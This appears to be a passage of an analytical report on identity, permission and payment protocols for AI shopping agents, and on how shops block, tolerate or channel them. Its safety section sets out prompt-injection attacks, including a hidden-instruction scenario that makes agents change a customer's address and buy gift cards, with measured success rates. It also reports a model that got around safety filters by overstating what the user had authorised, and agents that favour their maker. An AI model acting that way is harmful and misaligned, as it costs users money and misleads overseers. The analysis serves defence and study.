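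The exchange form might exist only as a web page. In that case, Atlas's browser can prove that it belongs to the same session, and Manzanita sets a cookie that carries the customer's permissions to the site. If the customer granted only "orders:read", Atlas should be able to see the order but not make the exchange. That limit holds only if Manzanita checks the permission on every page that can change something, and a shop that added the protocol to an old website could easily miss one of those pages.

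Signing in also gives Atlas lasting access, so the customer doesn't have to return to the sign-in page each time. Either the customer or Manzanita can revoke that access. In Charles's software, the token behind this access changes whenever the agent renews it, and the customer can narrow what it permits. How fast a revocation takes effect depends on the shop. If session tokens lasted ten minutes and Manzanita checked only their signatures, Atlas could keep working for up to ten minutes after the customer withdrew permission.

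A scope still permits much more than one errand requires. A customer who grants "orders:write" to exchange one jacket also lets Atlas return everything else that is eligible. Charles describes an extension that would help with this. The company proposes one exact action, such as exchanging this jacket for that one for an extra $30, and the customer approves it. If the extra cost rises to $40, the company has to ask again, and it carries out an approved action at most once. PyTorchKR notes that, as of November, the main protocol still listed signed approvals and payments tied to them as future work.

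A company can also let the agent sign in with the customer's email and password. This keeps the main weakness of the old arrangement, but the company can grant such an agent fewer scopes than one whose user signed in on the company's page.

### A server that works for the user

Poppy leaves the record of the customer's permission with each company, so someone who used 30 companies would have 30 places to check. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a design in which a "person server" chosen by the user can hold these records instead. Hardt also edited the OAuth 2.0 standard.

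AAuth gives each running copy of an agent its own name and signing key. When Atlas contacts a hotel for the first time, the hotel, in the simplest case, checks the signature and decides what to allow. If the hotel needs the user's consent, it can reply with a link for the user to open. This first contact also serves as registration, whereas under OAuth the agent's maker would normally have had to register with the hotel beforehand.

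With a person server, the hotel gives Atlas a token describing the access it needs. Atlas sends the token to the user's person server, which asks the user for approval and returns another token confirming their identity and consent. The hotel still applies its own rules. The user can also approve a "mission" in ordinary words, such as arranging a weekend in Lisbon. The person server logs the agent's requests and checks whether each new one fits the mission.

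This could catch an agent that began by booking a hotel and then asked for access to the user's bank. It would also put a record of the user's whole trip, and perhaps much of their life, on one server. AAuth lets users pick that server, which is a safeguard, but most people would probably accept whichever one came with their agent. The July version is a personal draft that isn't backed by a working group, and it expires on January 5, 2027, unless Hardt replaces it.

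### Paying for the warmer jacket

Exchanging the jacket for a warmer one may cost $30, and a different set of protocols handles payments. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, the agent gives the shop a payment token instead of a card number. The token can be limited to that shop and to a maximum amount.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the customer agreed to in signed statements called mandates. If Atlas bought a $300 jacket and the customer had signed a mandate for a $30 exchange, the customer would have good evidence in a dispute. A mandate can also set limits for a purchase that the agent makes later. This kind of mandate is weaker evidence, because many bad purchases would satisfy an instruction like "find a warm jacket under $300."

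Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP), developed with Cloudflare, identifies the agent to the shop. Visa and OpenAI partnered in June 2026 to help developers and merchants accept Visa payments that AI agents start (PYMNTS, *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, puts its reach at about 175 million merchants. That is roughly how many places accept Visa, but far fewer are likely to check agents' signatures.

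| Protocol | Main backers | First published | What it proves or arranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force | 2025, still a draft | Proves which company's agent signed the request |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa and Cloudflare | October 2025 | Proves which agent is making each request |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Sierra and Meta | October 2026 | Proves which customer the agent acts for and what access they granted |
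| Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT) | Decagon and Instinct | October 2026 | Proves the agent's identity and its customer's authority |
| AAuth | Dick Hardt of Hellō | Personal draft | Proves the agent's identity and, with a person server, the user's identity and consent |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | September 2025 | Arranges checkout and passes a limited payment token |
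| Agent Payments Protocol | Google | September 2025 | Proves that the customer approved a purchase or set limits for it |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, with Shopify and retailers | January 2026 | Arranges product search, checkout and service after the sale |

A shop could need four of these protocols for one sale: TAP to recognize the agent, Poppy to confirm the customer's permission, UCP to run the checkout and AP2 to record the approval. poppy.md predicts that some of the protocols will merge or fall out of use. PACT launched on the same day as Poppy with much the same purpose, and its designers are now contributing to Poppy's working group. Stripe and Shopify joined both Visa's protocol and Poppy, which suggests they are preparing for several outcomes.

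### Who has joined and what works

OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined Poppy when it launched, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*. OpenAI's absence was odd because its chairman, Bret Taylor, also leads Sierra. OpenAI joined three days later as one of 35 new "design partners", along with Visa and Cloudflare. As of October 11, the announcements had not named Anthropic, Google or Amazon, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026). Google and Anthropic support other agent protocols and may prefer those. Amazon has less to gain, since Poppy helps companies admit agents on their own terms and Amazon wanted Muse to stay away.

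By mid-November Poppy had more than 100 partners. Sierra said that every Shopify store now publishes the file automatically, and that Muse looks for the file first on every site it visits. If that works as described, merchants who have never heard of the protocol already take part in it.

The only check on these claims covered just four sites. On November 17, PyTorchKR found that three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury still served version 0.4 of the file. That version is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 could not have used their files. The three stores are probably little better as evidence than one, because Shopify generates their files. The new version had also been out for only a few days, so the mismatch may have been a brief delay. A better measure would be how many returns, bookings and payments agents complete through the protocol, but nobody has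 published that.

The three companies that Sierra presented as live users were at very different stages. Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances, sort expenses and request transfers, which go through the account's usual approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and retrieve bookings, and members of its loyalty program can use one to look for business-class upgrades. Purchases within the conversation were still in development. Synchrony, which provides store credit cards, was only exploring how agents might help customers find products they could afford.

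Mercury is the most interesting of the three because it accepts requests to move money, which JPMorgan refuses to take from outside agents. Mercury already had approval rules for employees who could prepare a payment but not send it, and those rules suit agents well.

On November 23, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on protocols to let their agents communicate. Agreement among agent makers would help sites that don't want to support eight protocols, but it wouldn't require any site to admit agents.

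### Who decides which agents get in

The controls that let a company admit agents safely also let it choose among them for commercial reasons. Poppy advertises on its home page that companies can control "which personal agents to allow". Unlike a bot score, a signature lets a shop admit Muse and refuse a small competitor, or charge them different prices. In the earlier example, a shop with advertising needed $3.50 an order to make up for admitting an agent. It could charge a rival that amount and a partner nothing.

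A company can also leave out functions that cost it money. An airline could let agents buy upgrades but not claim refunds. Sharing a session with the airline's web pages wouldn't necessarily let an agent claim one, because the airline decides what agents may do there too. But an agent that signed in with the customer's password could open the refund page. The customer may therefore have a safer agent that does less of what they want.

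The protocol is free, but Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects the money to go to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions, sees the sessions or carries the liability. Neely argues that most customers will accept the defaults, which effectively makes them the standard. A company that sees sessions at many businesses could also learn about demand in a way no single business can. Neely supports open standards but urges businesses to ask whether an uncertified agent can still reach them.

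Certification would burden small agent makers the most. If 1,000 sites each admitted only agents they had approved, and each approval took an agent's maker 20 hours at $100 an hour, getting into all of them would cost $2 million. That is $2 per user for a maker with a million users, but $2,000 per user for a maker with 1,000. A shared registry could cut this cost to a single approval, but whoever ran the registry could then shut an agent out of all 1,000 sites at once.

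People who run an agent on their own computer can get an identity under Web Bot Auth by creating a key for free and publishing it on a domain that costs about $10 a year. But few sites would recognize that identity, and it would single out one person everywhere the agent went, much like a tracking cookie, whereas a ChatGPT user shares OpenAI's signature with millions of others. Charles says that the Poppy software gives each company a different identifier for the same user, so that companies can't match their records. Someone who owns the only agent on a domain would lose most of that protection.

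A signature also doesn't show that an agent behaves well. A fraudster can buy a $10 domain too, and a hijacked agent's signature remains valid. But a signature does give the site someone to hold responsible. If agents with Meta's signature repeatedly place fraudulent orders, the site can complain to Meta, limit what Muse may do or exclude it. This gives large makers a reason to police their agents, but it does little against a maker that can discard its domain and buy another. Sites will therefore tend to distrust domains they haven't seen before, which keeps out honest newcomers as well as fraudsters.

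Personal Agent Protocol replies that today's alternative is "all or nothing". Either the company blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can. Companies put more and more effort into detecting agents, and agents into avoiding detection. The protocol's designers don't think this can last, and they say their scale of permissions would be better for both sides. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations to agents whose users have signed in, and require the user's approval for a booking.

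That is a good reply to people who would rather have no protocol, because a customer at a bank that blocks agents loses nothing if the bank starts letting agents read balances. It is weaker for people who want a protocol with fairer admission rules. Companies had also reached some compromises before Poppy, including Plaid's tokens at banks and Walmart's spending caps, though each worked only for the company's own partners.

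The customer's bargaining position depends on whether the agent can still use a company's ordinary pages when the protocol offers too little. If it can, a company that leaves refunds out of the protocol will still have agents using its refund page. Muse looks for Poppy first, which suggests that it still has other ways to use a site. But an agent's maker could promise its partners that the agent won't use anything they withhold, as ByteDance did with its phone assistant. Those companies could then refuse the agent without having to detect it.

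Europe's backup rule for banks, which lets licensed companies use the customer pages when an API fails, is a model for the fairer version. An agent protocol could have a similar rule that lets an identified agent, with the customer's permission, use the website for anything the customer can do there that the company's agent interface doesn't offer. Poppy already has the technical parts for this, because it lets a signed-in agent browse the site under its user's permissions. Its backers would have to require participating companies to allow that access, and some of the companies they most want to attract might stay away as a result.

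## Safety when agents are blocked, tolerated or channeled

Platforms that refuse agents usually say this protects customers, and the designers of agent protocols say that letting agents in does too. Each side can be partly right, because agents can do harm in several ways and a policy that prevents one harm may encourage another.

An attacker can hijack an agent with a prompt injection. An agent can also make a mistake, such as booking the wrong day. Its user may misuse it, for example to open hundreds of fake accounts. The agent may also go against its user's instructions to finish a task, or favor its maker or the platform over its user when choosing what to buy. Most of the recent measurements concern hijacking.

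### How often hidden instructions work

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects prompt injections that a working browser agent encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity. They started with about 1.1 million different pages, and three AI models classified 5.3% of them as containing a real attempt to redirect an agent. This percentage doesn't apply to the web as a whole, because filters had already flagged most of these pages as suspicious.

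The researchers then gave seven AI models 1,024 tasks on rewritten copies of such pages. The injections as originally worded succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. But when an automated attacker could see each failure and revise the text, with up to 64 tries, it succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five. Many of these attacks only corrupted the agent's answer. When the attack had to change something, such as a file or a message, it succeeded on 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 29% against GPT-5.5 and at least 59% against each of the others.

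*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result for browser tasks. Hand-written attacks failed in all 140 trials against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though with that number of trials the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its instructions told it to follow any notice on the page. Both models did far worse on coding tasks, where one method of attack succeeded in all 40 trials against Sonnet 4.6. An agent that both shops and runs code may therefore be much easier to hijack than its browser results suggest.

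The two studies used different models, but the attacker's effort probably explains much of the gap. Saban suspects that models have learned to reject the phrases people typically write, and that automated attackers find wording the models don't recognize. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 argues that real attackers usually can't practice on their exact target and risk discovery if they try repeatedly. That is less true of a popular personal agent, because an attacker can subscribe to the same agent and practice on it.

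Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Attacks worked in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with its strongest safeguards, which check both what the agent reads and what it is about to do. This is encouraging, but if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.7% of scenarios. The attacks also weren't tailored to Fable 5.1, because red teamers had developed them against an older model.

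Models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. In February, according to VentureBeat, attackers given 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. By September, attackers given the same number of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 desktop scenarios, though the tests may have differed. Other developers' models do worse on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the strongest model from another developer and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

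Filters that look for injections also cause false alarms. The small detector that Chen and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages when it read their HTML. An agent that read 20 such pages per errand would hit at least one false alarm in 24% of errands. GPT-6 Astra, used as a detector, wrongly flagged 14.3%, which would interrupt 95% of errands. Ordinary pages may cause fewer alarms than these test pages, which the researchers made from suspicious ones. But if an agent often stops to ask whether a page is safe, its user may start saying yes without looking.

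There is less evidence on the other harms. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, 112 harmful computer tasks, including surveillance and large-scale abuse. The model refused 86%. During internal use, Anthropic also caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, but a service that handles ten million completions a day could still have hundreds of them daily. None of these tests measures how often an agent buys the wrong thing when nobody has attacked it, or how many customers have lost money to a hijacked agent.

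### What agent makers disclose

A shop deciding whether to admit an agent would want to know who makes it and how well it resists attacks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the makers of 30 leading agents had published by the end of 2025. Seven agents had a stable user-agent string and published network addresses that a website could check. Six used a string like Chrome's and home or local addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

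The makers of 25 agents in the index disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Perplexity's Comet was more autonomous than most agents in the index and didn't stop for approval before sensitive steps, yet the researchers found no published safety evaluation of it.

The researchers relied on public documents and didn't test the agents, so some makers may have run tests they didn't publish. Thirteen of the 30 products are for businesses. The index also predates Muse and the protocols that now give agents a standard way to identify themselves. Even so, a shop at the start of 2026 could learn very little about most of the agents visiting it, which made a general block easier to defend.

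### A hijacked agent at a shop that blocks agents

Suppose 100,000 customers of a shop have agents, and each agent reads a blog's review of coffee grinders. Someone has hidden an instruction in the page telling agents to change the customer's delivery address at the shop and order a $200 gift card. One agent in 100 obeys. The security company Zenity demonstrated a similar attack. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that a hijacked agent changed the shipping address on an Amazon account, and Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, placed the order.

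If the shop's block works, it keeps the hijacked agents out of the accounts and protects the customers' addresses and money there. The same agents may still do damage in the customers' email or at another shop. It follows from how a block works that the shop's own exposure falls, but nobody has published a comparison of fraud at similar shops with and without a block, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

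The benefit also depends on what blocked customers do next. If they all shop by hand, no gift cards go missing. Suppose instead that one in ten switches to an agent that the shop can't detect and that attackers can hijack five times as often as the original. Of those 10,000 agents, 500 would follow the hidden instruction, half as many as if the shop had admitted all the original agents. In general, blocking increases the number of hijacked agents if the share of customers who switch, multiplied by the ratio of the new agents' hijack rate to the original agents' rate, is more than one.

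On Gray Swan's benchmark, switching from Fable 5.1 to most other developers' models would make a customer at least 24 times as exposed. At that ratio, blocking Fable 5.1 could increase customers' overall exposure if just over 4% of them switched. However, the benchmark covers desktops, coding and other tools but not browsers. Most people whose agent stops working also probably place the order themselves. Nobody has measured the share who switch, which is the figure a shop would need most.

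A block based on names or signatures can also stop the wrong agents. It would have stopped ChatGPT Agent, which identified itself and had its own published safety report, but missed an agent that posed as Chrome. Developers would learn that agents lose access if they identify themselves, so it's plausible that blocking leads them to disguise their agents. The index shows that some agents already imitate people, but not that they started because websites blocked them.

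There is better historical evidence that people will share passwords if they have no other way to use a service they want. Millions of bank customers gave theirs to aggregators. A company that blocks agents without offering tokens encourages its customers to do the same, and they may then be slow to report a theft because they broke the rules by sharing their passwords.

Other customers will use the shop's own assistant. The shop can limit what the assistant does and keep full records of it, but the assistant may recommend whatever earns the shop the most. It can also be attacked. In Zenity's demonstration, OpenAI's restrictions stopped the outside agent from clicking the final purchase button, but Rufus completed the order. A shop therefore needs to treat an agent's requests to its assistant with as much suspicion as requests to its checkout.

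### The same agent at a shop that tolerates it

At a shop that tolerates agents, a hijacked agent is already logged in. It changes the delivery address to the stranger's, puts the gift card in the basket and pays with the saved card. If 1,000 agents obey, the loss is $200,000 unless the shop's ordinary fraud checks block the orders. Some checks would, since a shop may ask for the card number again before it ships to a new address. The address also stays changed after the attack, so the customer's next order by hand could go to the stranger.

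The agent has all these powers because the shop can't distinguish it from the customer, and it can also reach beyond the shop. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, under a rule called the same-origin policy. An agent that works across all of a customer's tabs can carry information or commands between them. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) studied seven browsers with built-in agents. Four of them opened ways around the rule, and the researchers successfully attacked one, the University of Washington reported. A separate academic study of eight browser agents found 30 privacy vulnerabilities, at least one in each agent (Help Net Security, *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices*).

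The shop's records won't help much when the customer complains, because they show the customer's own cookie, home address and laptop, just as they would if the customer had bought the gift card. The shop can refuse a refund to someone who did nothing wrong, or it can refund everyone who blames an agent, which dishonest customers will soon exploit. Studies of bot detection suggest that typing and pointer movements could sometimes show whether the customer or an agent bought the card, but only if the shop had recorded them and the visit had lasted long enough.

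The agent's maker may keep a better record of what the agent did. About a third of the agents in the index showed their users a detailed log of each action. A maker can also add its own checks, as OpenAI did by requiring the user's approval at checkout. These checks protect customers without the shop's help, but each maker decides how much protection to offer, and the shop can't tell which agents have them.

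Toleration gives the customer the most choice of agent. The customer can pick one that compares the shop with its rivals, and that agent can use the refund page as well as the checkout. If the agent favors its maker, the customer can replace it without the shop's permission. This freedom is also a safety benefit, though it is harder to measure than gift card theft.

### The same agent at a shop that channels agents

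When a shop channels agents, the customer signs the agent in and chooses its permissions. Suppose the customer lets it read order history and place orders, but not change addresses. If the agent is hijacked and first tries to save a stranger's address, the request fails. Because the request is unusual, the shop can also treat it as a warning and pause the agent before it tries anything else.

The gift card is a harder problem, since buying one is placing an order. The shop could bar agents from buying gift cards, cap each order, or ask the customer to approve every purchase. Approval works only if the shop itself shows the customer the item, price and address, because a hijacked agent that wrote the approval request could describe the gift card as coffee.

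The table shows how much depends on such details. It assumes that fraud checks stop nothing and that the agent buys a $50 card instead under a $50 cap.

| Shop's policy | What happens | Gift cards bought | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Every customer shops by hand | 0 | $0 |
| Blocked | One in ten uses a hidden agent that is five times as easy to hijack | 500 | $100,000 |
| Tolerated | Agents have the whole account | 1,000 | $200,000 |
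| Channeled | Agents can place any order | 1,000 | $200,000 |
| Channeled | Agents can spend up to $50 | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| Channeled | Customers approve each order, and one in 20 doesn't read it | 50 | $10,000 |
| Channeled | Agents can't buy gift cards | 0 | $0 |

An interface with broad permissions is no safer against this attack than tolerating agents. The protection comes from the limits, and a shop in a hurry to sell through agents may set them loosely. So far the case for narrow scopes rests on how they work, since no shop has published how many fraudulent orders its scopes or spending caps have prevented.

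Researchers are working on limits that depend on more than one request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes a system that tracks a session's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Even if a customer had granted both scopes, such a system could refuse a gift card order placed minutes after an address change. Other systems let an agent pass part of its authority to a helper but never more than it has, so a hijacked agent without access to addresses couldn't create a helper that has it. The shop still has to enforce these limits on its own servers.

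Cleaning up is also easier. The customer can cancel the agent's token and keep the same password. The shop can search for other orders from the same agent in the past hour, hold them and tell the agent's maker. It could also suspend every gift card order from that agent until the maker finds the poisoned page, without affecting customers who shop by hand.

That power to suspend can also be misused. A shop could exclude an agent for repeatedly finding lower prices elsewhere and call the decision a security measure. Costly certification could also exclude small makers whose agents are more loyal to users than the large companies' agents are. These dangers are mostly hypothetical so far, though Walmart's control over what Muse can choose from and Google's role in certifying its rivals show how they might arise.

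A short list of approved agents may also help attackers, who would have fewer agents to prepare for. Nearly all the agents in the index already relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. More variety would offer only limited protection, though. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, an attacker who tailored the wording to each model eventually succeeded against all seven on 28% of tasks.

### Tracing an agent without tracking its user

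To investigate the gift cards, the shop needs to know more than which company made the agent. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that agents attach an identifier to some of their actions, such as purchases. The identifier could link a purchase to the agent, its user and the companies responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give an identifier to each running copy of an AI system, such as one chat session, much as a registration number identifies one Boeing 747. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified when an AI system can have a large effect, such as by moving money or contacting people.

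*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that, after an incident, this would let a shop restrict only the agent causing harm instead of every agent from the same maker. An ordinary OAuth token isn't enough for a wider investigation, because it doesn't link an agent's actions at different companies or connect a helper agent to the agent that created it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) argues that a service should be able to verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has that person's permission for the specific action. The newer sign-in protocols cover much of this. The hijacked agent would pass the first two checks, since it really is the customer's agent. Only a check on the action could stop the gift card, so verifying identity without narrow permissions would mainly help after the fact.

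Individual IDs matter more when one company runs many agents at once. Suppose 600 of one maker's 1,000 agents join an attack on another company. Signatures that named only the maker wouldn't show which agents took part, and individual IDs would help only if the agents kept attaching them during the attack.

The main objection to IDs is that they make people easier to track. Chan and colleagues treat the gap between companies' records as a problem for investigators, but it also protects privacy. A shop, a clinic and a dating site that all saw the same identifier could match their records. Using a different identifier for each company, as the Poppy software does, would make this harder, but the agent's maker could still connect the identifiers when a court or an agreed investigator asked. The maker would therefore still hold a sensitive record that an attacker or a government might want.

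*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to pick out particular agents and their users. Tailored injections worked far more often in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so an agent that announces its identity to every page would help an attacker choose the right injection.

Both problems are smaller if the agent identifies itself only when it needs to. It could read the coffee blog without an individual ID and present one to the shop at checkout, where money is at stake and the shop already knows the customer. Websites that want to charge agents for reading, or to block them, would dislike this, and their objection to bulk scraping would be reasonable. Some of them might be satisfied with a token that proves an agent comes from an approved maker without revealing which one.

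### Agents loyal to their users

Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar are more worried about whom agents serve. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, they argue that the first successful agents will probably belong to companies that already dominate the internet or hope to. These companies have users, data and billions invested in AI. Their agents would have detailed information about each user and could use it to steer purchases, charge sellers for recommendations and shape what people read. Switching would get harder every year, because a new agent would lack the information the old one had gathered.

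Their term "platform agent" covers more than a shop's own assistant. Muse would probably count, because Meta controls it and they name Meta as one of the companies, even though Muse is a user-side agent when it shops at Walmart. So an agent that Amazon blocks may not have been loyal to its user anyway.

They propose instead an "agent advocate" that acts only for its user and runs on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine several social networks' feeds, deal directly with sellers and make it easier to leave a platform. They also ask for competition rules, open standards for safety and for connecting services, and public access to computing power and to capable AI models that platforms don't own. Regulators might forbid platforms to block agents from their ordinary pages, or require them to offer an API to authorized agents. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent,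 Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) makes a similar case, and adds that making a model more capable doesn't make it more benevolent.

Kapoor and colleagues want agents to carry credentials that describe what they can do and lead back, probably through an anonymized identifier, to someone responsible for them. Independent clearinghouses would watch transactions for fraud, manipulation and prompt injection. Their proposal is therefore a kind of channeling, with admission rules that don't depend on the platform's commercial interests. However, whoever ran a clearinghouse would see many purchases and could become powerful too. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a clearinghouse would do only one job, while platforms bundle many. But payment networks also began with one job, and merchants have complained about their fees and rules for decades.

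Kapoor and colleagues also respond to several other objections. People may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient, just as most people use the big companies' chatbots. Earlier attempts to decentralize the internet have mostly failed. A company that starts out building loyal agents may change its mind once it has enough users. They reply that any movement toward advocates would still help, and that agents, unlike earlier tools, can work across platforms without the platforms' cooperation. That last point is weaker since the autumn of 2026, when Amazon stopped Meta's Muse within two weeks, because Meta has far more resources than a small maker of advocates would.

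They also call advocates a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. That goes too far, because a shop that relies on advertising would lose income, and some people would commit fraud with agents that no company monitors. The better claim is that customers would gain more than others lose, but that would need evidence.

The most serious difficulty is that a loyal agent may be easier to hijack. Kapoor and colleagues want advocates to run on open models, whose maker can't change them remotely. In tests by Chen and colleagues, about 90% of the revised attacks that tried to change something succeeded against the open models DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, compared with 8% against Sonnet 5. This isn't a fair test of open models in general, because both date from 2025 and are older than Sonnet 5. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro also did almost as badly, at 84%.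 But a customer choosing an advocate today might have to accept a higher risk of hijacking by strangers in return for less influence from a large company.

Part of that gap may be cheap to close. The detector that Chen and colleagues trained has 0.8 billion parameters, small enough for many laptops, and costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages on a rented processor. An advocate could combine such a filter with a shop's narrow scopes, so an attack that got past the filter would still fail at the checkout. Public money for open models could also pay to test them against injections, since few small makers can afford that testing.

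Agents also need loyalty tests, which wouldn't be hard to design. A researcher could send an agent 1,000 ordinary shopping requests and randomly vary which of two equally good shops appears to be its maker's partner. If the agent picked the partner 650 times, it would clearly be favoring its maker's partner. Regulators or shops could ask for this result along with the injection figures before they certify an agent. The same test would work on a platform's own assistant.
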